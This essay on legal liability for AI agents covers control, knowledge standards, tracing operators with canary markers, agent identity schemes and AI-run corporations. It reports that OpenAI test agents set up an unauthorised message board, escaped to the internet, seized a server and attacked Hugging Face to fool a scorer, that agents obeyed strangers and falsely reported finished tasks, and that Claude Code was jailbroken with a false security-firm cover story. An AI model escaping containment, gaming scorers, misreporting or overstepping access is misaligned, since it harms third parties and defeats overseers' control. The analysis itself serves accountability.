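| Access | Taylor and Bockarie planned attacks together | Passwords and other credentials that the principal gave the agent | Thieves and impostors can use them too |
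| Stopping operations | Bemba ordered the withdrawal | A stop switch, or the power to cancel the agent's passwords | Hosting companies and model providers may also have it |

### Prompts, budgets, credentials and stop switches

The prompt is often the best evidence of what someone wanted, but the power to change it is better evidence of continuing control. A client who supplied one sentence through a broker may have had no access to the agent afterwards. MJ Rathbun's operator could rewrite the agent's instructions at any time, even if the agent wrote some of the important lines itself. Investigators should therefore look for edit histories and administrator accounts as well as the last instruction.

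A budget is more ambiguous evidence of control. Someone who pays an agent's bills can often stop it by ceasing to pay, so money affects an agent more directly than US funding affected the Contras. But the payer may be an accountant or a customer who has no say over the agent's work. A spending limit that one person adjusts as the task proceeds is better evidence than a single payment.

Credentials can link an agent to a principal who uses a false name. If an agent can read a company's private files, someone with access to those files probably gave it access too, unless the agent or a thief got the password another way. Relying on credentials alone is risky, because in the July intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used credentials they had taken from the victim.

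Control of an agent's stop switch seems closest to the material ability to prevent crimes, but that test alone would cover too many people, including a model provider that can close an account and a hosting company that can turn off a machine. In the *Halilović* appeal (2007), the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges observed that a police officer may be able to prevent and punish crimes in his area without being the criminals' superior. He must also stand above them in some formal or informal hierarchy. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be someone who can both stop the agent and decide what it works on. This would normally include the operator and exclude the provider.

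*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, shows why even an owner's access to an AI agent may not establish who controlled it. Shapira's team gave agents lasting memory, email accounts, chat access and the ability to run commands on their machines. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes normally and sometimes trying to make them misbehave. In some of the eleven cases the paper describes, agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or accepted a false identity. In one, an outsider gained partial control of a system. Several agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the machine showed otherwise.

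The study was exploratory, and the researchers selected these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases do not show how often agents obey strangers. But they show that owning an agent is weak evidence of having ordered what it did, so an investigator needs a record of who sent each instruction and how the agent checked the sender's identity.

An owner could use the same finding as a defence and argue that an agent which obeys anyone is under nobody's control. Perišić benefited from a similar point when the evidence suggested that the commander at Zagreb had disregarded him. But an owner who could have limited the agent to known senders, or disconnected it, still had the ability to prevent the harm. If he left it open to strangers, the better conclusion is usually that he exercised his control badly. The defence would be much stronger if an intruder had locked him out.

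Distance also limits the operator of a software agent less than it limited Bemba, whose investigators had to cross a border and find witnesses in a war zone. An operator can change an agent's instructions as easily from another continent as from the next room. Inattention more often separates principals from their agents, but it does not reduce what a principal is able to do.

### Who controlled the clinic drone

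In the clinic case, the office abroad set the agent's task and had a working link to the group. After *Bemba*, prosecutors would have to name in the charges the precautions the office omitted, such as a list of medical sites or human confirmation of each target, and show that the system allowed them at the time. Distance would be a poor excuse, because the office could have taken these precautions remotely.

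Distance would be a better excuse for what happened afterwards. The office might need the armed group's help to reach the ruins and interview survivors, much as Bemba's investigators needed help from local officials. A court would have to consider this before it could fairly blame the officer for a poor on-site investigation. But the officer could still have suspended further flights and preserved the agent's logs.

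The local commander was closer to the clinic but may have had less control. If the agent chose its target after recall had become impossible, the commander could have refused to launch the drone but could not have stopped the attack once the danger was apparent.

Aiding and abetting, which Taylor was convicted of, would be hard to prove against the officials who supplied the drone. It requires a crime for them to aid, and nobody seems to have intended to attack a clinic. That might change if the group was already bombing clinics deliberately and the officials kept sending drones.

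A state can be held responsible without identifying a guilty individual. If the office is part of the foreign state's armed forces, its instruction is the state's own act, and the survivors do not need to meet the *Nicaragua* or *Tadić* test. If the office belongs to the armed group, the survivors have to rely on the state's money and equipment, which are not enough under either test. *Tadić* would also require the state to have had a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions, and *Nicaragua* would require it to have controlled the operation that hit the clinic. The best evidence of either is probably with whoever is at the other end of the encrypted link, whom the survivors know only by a call sign.

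## What the principal knew, or avoided knowing

An operator on another continent may be able to stop an agent but not know that it needs to be stopped. Courts treat control and knowledge as separate questions, and a principal who sets a goal and then stops watching may have a lot of control but know very little about what the agent is doing. Whether that principal is liable for the harm then depends on how much knowledge the law requires.

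### From actual knowledge to carelessness

Actual knowledge means the principal is aware that the agent is doing the harmful thing or is about to. A prosecutor can prove it without a confession. Bemba's trial judges, for example, inferred that he knew of his soldiers' crimes partly from news reports that had reached him.

The Yugoslavia tribunal could also convict a superior who "had reason to know". Its appeals judges in Čelebići read this narrowly, requiring that the superior had information that put him on notice of possible crimes and called for further inquiry. The information could be general, such as a report that some of his soldiers were violent or had been drinking before a mission, and it counted even if he had not read the report. But the judges would not convict a superior merely for neglecting to gather information.

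Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute applies a "should have known" test to military commanders. In the Bemba case in 2009, the ICC's pre-trial judges interpreted this to mean that a commander must actively find out what his troops are doing, even if no warning has reached him. Article 28(b) gives civilian superiors more protection by using a "consciously disregarded" test.

Negligence in civil law depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen this kind of harm and taken more care. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, generally requires that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation.

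The table applies each standard to a case in which an operator told an agent only to get a competitor's listing removed, and the agent then filed false safety complaints. The war crimes standards would not legally apply to this case, but they are useful for comparison.

| Standard | What the accuser must show | The operator with the vague goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual knowledge | Awareness of the harmful conduct | Safe unless a message or report shows awareness of the false complaints |
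| "Had reason to know" | Information calling for inquiry had reached the principal | At risk if someone had already complained that the agent invents evidence |
| "Should have known" | A diligent superior would have found out | At risk for never checking |
| "Consciously disregarded" | The principal ignored information that clearly indicated the crimes | Safe if the earlier complaint went unread |
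| Foreseeability in negligence | A reasonable person would have expected this kind of harm | Depends on how widely people know that agents lie to reach such goals |
| Intent under the CFAA | The principal intended access without authorisation | Probably safe, since the goal called for no break-in |

A principal who received no warning and never looked can be held responsible only under a "should have known" or negligence standard. The choice of standard could decide the clinic case. If the officer behind the call sign acts as a military commander, never asking what the drone hit could satisfy the knowledge element. If the officer is a civilian superior, a prosecutor would need to show that the officer received clear information and ignored it.

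### Choosing not to find out

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat people who suspect the truth and take care not to confirm it as if they knew. The US Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for conflicting patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, and that recklessness is not enough.

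According to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a court may distinguish between an organisation that deploys a very capable agent and deliberately avoids asking how the agent reaches its goals, and one whose agent did something genuinely unexpected.

Wilful blindness requires deliberate steps to avoid knowing, a requirement that fits AI agents less well than human staff. Staff talk, so a boss who wants to stay ignorant usually has to tell them to stop reporting. An agent may report nothing unless someone sets it up to report, so its operator can stay ignorant by doing nothing. Wilful blindness could therefore cover an operator who switches off logging after the first complaint, but probably not one who never switched it on.

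MJ Rathbun's operator falls somewhere between carelessness and wilful blindness. By telling the agent "you respond, dont ask me", the operator deliberately chose to hear less. But the agent was asking about comments on its code, and there is no sign that the operator thought an attack on a named person was likely. The operator had also asked for a blog to follow the work. That looks closer to carelessness, at least until the angry reactions arrived. After that, the operator knew there was a problem and still left the agent running.

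### A student's worm and the intent to hack

American prosecutors have dealt before with a program that did more harm than its author intended. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He launched it from a machine at MIT to hide where it came from. He wanted to expose weak security and had designed the worm to spread unnoticed. But he misjudged how often it would copy itself, and computers at universities and military sites slowed down or crashed. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

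In *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris argued that he had never meant to cause damage. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the CFAA, as it then stood, required him to intend the unauthorised access but not the damage. So a person can be guilty under the statute for harm their program caused without further direction, even if they did not want that harm.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, use the case to argue that OpenAI could face liability for the Hugging Face intrusion. They rely on a provision of the current CFAA that punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. They think it could be reckless to run a model that is good at hacking with its safeguards off and a link to the outside.

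This provision requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. Morris wrote his worm to enter computers he had no right to use. OpenAI wanted its models to break into targets inside the test, and nothing published suggests that anyone there wanted them inside Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court allowed a claim that a remote software update had damaged a car, but Porsche had meant to send the update. A prosecutor would have to show that a reckless decision about a test amounted to an intention to access a stranger's computers, and neither case shows how.

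If a user gives a broad goal to an agent with known hacking ability and the agent breaks into a system, the law firm Alston & Bird expects argument over whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to count as the user's knowing conduct. Intent is much harder to prove if nobody could reasonably have anticipated the break-in. The firm says the analysis could change if the operator had ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly granted excessive permissions.

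An explicit warning mattered in a civil case the firm describes. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser agent Comet shopped on Amazon for customers who had given it their passwords. Amazon alleged that the agent kept entering their accounts after it had told Perplexity to stop. The judge thought Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. The judge focused on the continued access after Amazon's refusal, not on whether a human had directed each visit.

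### How much warning a criminal court expects

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* is more sceptical about criminal charges against developers. Its examples concern deaths, not hacking, but they suggest how specific a warning has to be. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fire, alleging that the company knew the car's fuel tank was dangerous. The jury acquitted Ford. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company that ran it, but they charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a show.

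A contrasting example is Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. In about 30 earlier incidents, the dogs had threatened or attacked people and other animals or been out of control. People had told her to muzzle and train them, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them. California's Supreme Court held that murder by implied malice requires awareness of endangering another person's life, but not awareness that death is highly probable.

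Just Security concludes that a developer's general awareness that models can do harm is unlikely to be enough. A developer would be at greater risk if it received repeated, credible warnings of a specific and serious danger and then refused to adopt feasible, widely recognised safeguards. That seems a fair reading of the cases, though a jury's acquittal of one carmaker is weak evidence of what the law allows.

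British law may leave a larger gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. The firm asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of serious cyber harm.

All of these lawyers except Just Security's wrote about the July intrusion within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. They did not yet have the company's technical report, which contains the best evidence of what its staff had noticed beforehand.

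### What OpenAI's staff had seen

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking for it on Artifactory, a server from which OpenAI's agents fetched software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around that time, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

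On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, the same hacking test that the agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face two weeks later. The responders worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

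The agents' traffic then knocked out the server late on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account and add-on scripts that could run commands, which meant the agents had gained administrator-level control. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to the software's developer. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

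One team knew about the events in May, and the on-call staff identified the message board in June, eight days before the administrator-level compromise came to light. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. OpenAI does not say what the people who approved the restart had heard about the May events or the board, which is probably the most important missing fact.

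In the podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), Peter Salib, a law professor, suggests that the silence in May may have occurred because the person who saw the message board noticed only one agent posting and didn't realise there were others. He adds that an agent breaking its limits would cause alarm unless agents tried such things all the time. This is speculation, but if he is right, the individual looks less careless and the company more so, because an organisation whose agents constantly test their limits has long been on notice.

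### What the outside investigators found

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, gives some support to that suggestion. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. But the interviews took place after the intrusion, so they don't establish when each researcher learned this.

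The investigation was not meant to establish who knew what. OpenAI limited its scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own investigation process. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and did not check its technical report. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR states that all important redactions were mentioned. The public still relies mainly on OpenAI for information about the events of May and the decisions of its staff.

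A principal can give a precise rule and still create strong pressure to break it. METR established that the agents' instructions told them to use one particular vulnerability and warned that any other method would fail the test. But many of the tasks (30 to 40%, according to the test's creators) were impossible to solve that way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. METR believes they did so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

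### Whether the company was on notice

American courts disagree about whether to add up what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court approved a jury instruction that a bank knows the sum of what its employees know within the scope of their jobs. Another appeals court rejected that approach in 2010, in a fraud case against the contractor SAIC, because it allowed a company to be found to know something that no single employee knew. The choice would matter a great deal for OpenAI. Its staff together observed agents that had organised themselves, reached the internet and taken over a server, but each group may have seen only part of this.

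No published evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI actually knew that agents were attacking Hugging Face. The "consciously disregarded" standard would also be hard to meet. The closest evidence for it is the advice of 27 June to let the run continue, but the agents' misuse of an internal server did not clearly indicate that they would attack another company.

"Had reason to know" is easier to argue, since even a general warning can call for further inquiry. On 26 May agents had even used Hugging Face users' publicly exposed passwords to create a repository on its site. OpenAI doesn't say that anyone noticed this at the time, and it has found no link to the July attack.

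Negligence would be the easiest case to make. OpenAI's best defence is that it repaired the flaw it had found, and that the agents escaped through a different one that nobody knew about. The reply is that the main warning was the agents' weeks-long search for any way out, which made it foreseeable that they would find another.

OpenAI has since said that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It was already using such monitoring on its internal coding agents, but had focused less on research tests. A claimant would want to quote OpenAI's statement as proof that a precaution was available. American evidence rules generally bar the use of later improvements to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them, but allow their use to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes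 it.

However a court would judge OpenAI's conduct, the next company will find it harder to claim it was surprised, as Mishcon de Reya also note. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

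### People who set a goal and not a rule

The OpenAI staff who wrote the agents' instructions did not want them to cheat. Other principals may welcome cheating, as long as they don't have to ask for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025).

Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make more money by lying. In the first study, 597 people were divided into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them and instructed it in different ways:

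- Some wrote a rule, stating which number the machine should report for each roll.
- Some chose one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from, which were honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest.
- Some set a goal on a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The figure fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. A second study, of 801 people, let participants in the machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and their results were very similar.

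The dial result needs some care because Köbis and colleagues counted any setting other than full accuracy as cheating. A person who moved the dial one notch counted as partly dishonest. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated this way set the dial to maximum profit. The sums were also tiny, and nobody outside the experiment lost anything.

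Most people instruct today's agents in ordinary language, and requests for dishonesty were far less common that way than with the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI model. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some dishonesty, while outside raters put the share at 40%. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

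The agents' responses differed far more. When asked to cheat fully, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time in the die game and 61% in a tax-evasion game, while human agents complied 42% and 26% of the time. These models are old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. But the comparison shows that principals lose a protection when they replace people with software, because a human intermediary may refuse and may remember being asked.

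*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, a follow-up by Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, used the same dial with 788 people. It is only a partial replication because two of its researchers had worked on the original experiments and it had no group of people who reported for themselves. It again found little honesty with the original labels, with 11% of people choosing full accuracy.

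Engelmann and colleagues tested whether people cheated because they couldn't tell what the machine would do. They gave half the participants a preview of what it would report at each setting. These participants explored many more settings but cheated just as much. Changing the labels to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" lowered the average setting from 4.8 to 3.6 out of 7, but a fifth of the people who saw the new labels still chose the maximum.

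The preview result is the most useful for a court, because people who had seen exactly what the machine would do were still willing to choose a setting called "maximize profit". A vague instruction is therefore weak evidence that the person giving it didn't know what would follow. They may just have preferred not to put it into words.

### Whether vagueness and thin records pay

Suppose two firms rent out agents, and both firms' agents start filing false complaints. The first firm discovers the problem in its logs on Monday and fixes it on Wednesday. The second keeps no logs, and its agents continue for a month. If liability depends on actual knowledge, the first firm is in more danger even though the second did far more harm, because the first firm's own records prove it knew for two days and the second has no records to hand over.

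A knowledge requirement rewards vague instructions and sparse records, at least for a principal who expects trouble. The incentive for honest firms is more mixed. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to relax a safeguard, since a written risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. But the analysis helps only a company that acted sensibly on it. The public knows about OpenAI's alert of 27 June because the company had a tool that raised alerts and then published what happened, and it would be perverse if other companies responded by buying fewer such tools.

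A duty to monitor removes much of this advantage, because the principal is then at fault for failing to look. Company law in Delaware, where many American corporations are registered, already imposes a similar duty on directors. They can be liable to their company if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they ignore the warnings it produces. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak, because he had adequately alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. That duty protects the company and its shareholders, so legislators would have to create a separate one to protect outsiders whom an agent might harm.

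OpenAI's new internal rules suggest what such a duty might contain. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour. If the teams on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also deciding in advance who may stop a test. If the pause rule had covered the alert of 27 June, the responders would presumably have had to stop the run, because they had confirmed that the alert was real.

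The duty would have to vary with what the agent can do. A hobbyist can't be expected to read everything an agent writes in 59 hours, but can reasonably be expected to check posts about named people before they go out. Large operators would have to use software to monitor their agents, as METR did when it faced more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's analysis agents made errors that its staff missed for some time, so a principal who used a decent monitor and acted on its alerts should have a defence even if the monitor failed.

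In the clinic case, a duty to monitor would require the office abroad to find out what each strike had hit before sending the drone out again. An officer who never asked would be in breach from the second flight, and no one would have to prove what the officer suspected. A court could then treat missing strike reports as evidence against the office, whereas under a pure knowledge requirement they would be its best defense.

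## Whether the principal can be identified

A court can hold missing strike reports against the office abroad only if it can identify that office. Proof of control or knowledge doesn't help a victim who can't name the office as a defendant.

Courts can order a third party to identify an unknown defendant, but the victim has to know whom to ask. In the United States, a victim can sue a "John Doe" and ask for a subpoena that orders a company to identify its customer. In *Norwich Pharmacal* (1974), Britain's highest court made customs officials name the importers of a chemical that infringed a company's patent, although the officials had done nothing wrong. Shambaugh could seek a similar order against GitHub, which may hold an email address for MJ Rathbun's account.

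### Why the evidence is split

In the broker case, the marketplace has the false complaints and the network addresses they came from, while the model provider has the account and its logs. The marketplace's records don't show which provider that is. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider may hold the decisive record but have no efficient way to find it among all the sessions running at the same time. A complaint that an agent lied about someone on a particular day contains nothing the provider can search for.

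Chocron and colleagues accept that human hackers cause the same difficulty, and that investigators can solve individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. They worry about volume, because every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations and one operator can run many agents at once.

### A marker for the provider to find

Their solution is to put something distinctive where the agent will read it. Whatever an agent reads is likely to pass through the model, and so into the provider's logs. They call the marker a canary, and the procedure has four steps:

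1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The body works out what the agent reads and places a marker there. If the agent answers messages, the body can send it one. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next.
2. The body notes when the agent read the marker, then sends the marker and a narrow window of time to each participating provider.
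3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window. The search stays inside the company, so the body never sees other customers' text.
4. The provider ends up with a ranked list of matching sessions and the accounts behind them. It can warn or suspend an account holder, or pass the result on for legal process.

The simplest marker is a made-up reference code in a support message. A code is enough if the operator isn't trying to hide, although ordinary software sometimes drops it when summarising the text. For harder cases, the researchers use markers based on meaning, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. Each of these properties is common on its own, so the body secretly picks a combination. In one test, the body picked five properties from a list of thirty, and the provider counted a session as a match if it found at least three of the five.

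This method would have suited the MJ Rathbun case. The agent stayed active for days after the attack, so GitHub could have posted a comment containing an invented code and asked the main model providers to look for it. The operator's switching between providers would have mattered less, because whichever provider processed the comment would have received the code.

### How well the tracing worked

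Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings, none involving a real provider. They generated about 200,000 artificial conversations, placed markers in 10,000 pages from a public web archive, and built a hacking agent that attacked fifteen purpose-built websites. They recovered every reference code they had put into the conversations and the hacking exercises. The table gives the results for markers based on meaning, with five properties in each combination.

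| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking agent | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The error rate for the hacking agent is a rough estimate because it comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

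Even a low error rate can produce many false matches. Suppose 10,000 conversations are running during the window and one belongs to the culprit. An error rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 innocent matches. A stricter setting, requiring six of nine properties, cut the error rate to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent matches, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. The body could repeat the exercise and keep only the accounts that match each time, which would shorten the list quickly if the errors are independent. Even so, a match is a reason to examine an account but doesn't prove that its holder is the culprit. Chocron and colleagues want providers to review matches before acting on them, and to choose stricter settings where a mistake would do more damage.

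Hostile operators can weaken the markers by tampering with what the agent reads. Tampering had little effect for web pages in the tests, but in the worst case recovery of marked conversations fell to about 19%. In a separate test that used nine properties instead of five, recovery stayed at about 85%. Tampering also tended to make the agent's work worse, and the hacking agent solved fewer of its exercises.

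### Where tracing stops

The method needs a provider that keeps logs and is willing to search them. Chocron and colleagues therefore exclude agents whose models run on the operator's own machines. They also assume that the provider is honest. A provider that refuses to cooperate, or is in a country whose courts won't compel it to, can block the search. The method would probably fail for the clinic drone on both grounds.

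The account can also be in the name of someone who lent their name for money or whose identity was stolen, in which case the search leads investigators to the wrong person. Even without deception, a search in the broker case would end at the small firm that rented out the agent, because the firm paid for the model from its own account.

Chocron and colleagues reply that hosted models are so much more capable and convenient that even serious attackers use them. They cite a lone operator who combined tools from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into several Mexican government bodies. Their claim seems right for now, though the advantage of hosted models will shrink as free models improve.

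### From the account to the person who gave the orders

Their other example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to the company, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, its programming agent, to target about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and, over about ten days, banned accounts and notified affected organisations.

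The provider found the accounts in this campaign itself, without needing a canary, and could read the instructions that the human operators had typed. Even so, Anthropic named no person, ministry or military unit in its public report, which suggests that access to an account is not always enough to identify the principal. Anthropic expressed high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but published little of the evidence.

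After a provider finds an account, someone still has to establish who used it, since the name and payment details may be false. That person might work for an army unit, an intelligence service or a private contractor, and someone else may have chosen the thirty targets. The logs help with some of these questions by showing what the operators asked for, when they worked and which organisations interested them. A list of targets that would interest only one government is useful to an intelligence analyst, but a criminal court would also want seized devices, intercepted messages or an eyewitness.

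The phrase "state-sponsored" also leaves the legal question open. If the operators were officers of a state agency, their acts count as the state's own. If they were contractors, under the *Nicaragua* test someone would have to show that the state instructed them or controlled the operation.

Investigators can sometimes name individual suspects. In 2014, American prosecutors charged five officers of a Chinese army unit with hacking companies in the United States. None of them has stood trial there.

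### Identity set up in advance

Tracing begins after the harm, but many researchers would prefer agents to carry identification from the start. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system (roughly, one user's session). The ID would be linked to information such as the company running the system and any past incidents. They compared it to the tail number on an aircraft. If one agent started others, their IDs could link back to the first, which would help investigators find the source of a task that had passed through several subagents. The ID could also include the customer's name, visible only to the authorities.

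In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat linking an agent to a person as a separate matter, which they call identity binding. Someone verifies the identity of a person or company, then ties it to an agent or its actions. They compare this to the system for cars, in which anyone can read a licence plate and a registry records the owner.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) lists three things that a third party, such as a service the agent uses, should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user gave it permission for what it is doing. At present, agents often log in as the user, so the service can't tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens (digital passes) that name both the user and the agent.

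Payment companies have made some progress in identifying the principal. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of a transaction, and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. A signed mandate is good evidence of what someone authorised. In the broker case, however, it would probably contain only the broker's one sentence to the firm, not what the client had told the broker.

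Banks have to check who their customers are, and several proposals extend this to agents under the name "Know Your Agent". The checks in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) include who operates an agent, what it may do, who can stop it and "what legal person ultimately stands behind it". The last check matters most when the principal is hidden, but it's also the hardest to carry out, because existing bank checks assume a human account holder. *SoK* (2026) raises the question of who the customer is when an agent controls its own digital wallet.

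The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in November 2025 that it was too early to know whether these systems would work at scale. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that platforms increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in its own format. One company may therefore be unable to interpret an ID issued by another.

Someone who wants to hide also has little reason to use an ID. Chan, Kolt and colleagues advised services to keep admitting agents without one, perhaps with limits on how fast they could act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues instead that an organisation that wouldn't approve an unidentified human workforce has the same reason to turn away unidentified agents. A marketplace that turned them away would be harder for the broker's agent to use, provided that the marketplace could tell the agent from a human customer. But an ID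 proves only who registered the agent, and someone who can find a front person to open an account can find one to register an agent.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a more radical proposal in *How to Count AIs*. Peter Salib is the law professor who commented on OpenAI's silence in May. The paper separates two problems. "Thin" identity means connecting everything an AI does to a human principal. "Thick" identity means telling one AI agent from another, which is difficult because agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear.

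One paper opens with a story in which somebody lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

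One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. The law would require the human owners to be identifiable. The owner would give the company's digital certificate to an AI manager, which could grant narrower permissions to other agents. An act carrying the certificate would count as the company's act, and investigators could trace it to the owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

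The A-corp would also own property, including money and computing power, and victims could sue it. Arbel and colleagues think this would solve the thick identity problem too. An AI needs resources for almost any goal, so a manager would avoid risking the company's assets by sharing control only with agents that had the same goals. Badly run A-corps would go broke. The survivors would behave like single agents with assets to lose, so the threat of damages would deter them.

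They take up three objections: that the idea treats software too much like a person, that an AI might behave well only until it was strong enough not to, and that rich AI-run companies might gradually take power from humans. They answer the first by saying that their argument requires AIs only to respond to incentives, not to be conscious. That is fair in principle, but today's agents may not respond in the way the theory needs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a test score with little regard for anything else, and nobody knows whether the prospect of a damages award would have restrained them.

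An agent's act legally counts as the A-corp's only if the agent acts with a certificate, so a person who wants to cause harm in secret will run an agent without one. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough and discuss legal mandates. A mandate would work best if marketplaces, banks and hosting companies had to refuse agents without certificates. It would also need to require minimum assets or insurance, because an A-corp with a front person as its owner and an empty bank account would be an ordinary shell company run by software.

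### Agents whose owner is dead or hidden

Some agents may have no owner to register. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. The heirs may have inherited the software without knowing it existed, so it would be hard to blame them for failing to supervise it.

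Leibo and colleagues borrow a solution from maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage, and its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies in a country that won't help, so the law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If no owner comes forward to defend the case, a court can order the ship or its cargo sold to pay the judgment. In the same way, a court could seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

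The comparison with ships works better for an agent's money than for its software. A ship is in one port at a time, and an owner who wants it back has to appear in court. An agent may have copies elsewhere, so seizing one accomplishes little because a hidden owner can start another. But an agent that pays its own bills has an account, and a hosting company receives the payments. Hosting companies could ask customers to confirm their identity every year and suspend any agent for which nobody answers. That would catch most agents with dead owners before they hurt anyone, and wouldn't require a theory of AI personhood.

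Shell companies are a harder problem because someone will answer the yearly check for the company. Investigators then need to know who owns the company, and governments have not consistently required companies to disclose this. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners under a federal anti-money-laundering law.

### Which duties are law

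Very little of this is law yet. *AI Identity* (2026) reported in April that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents and that the United States had no federal legislation on AI identity. Existing duties mostly apply to accounts or to particular uses of AI.

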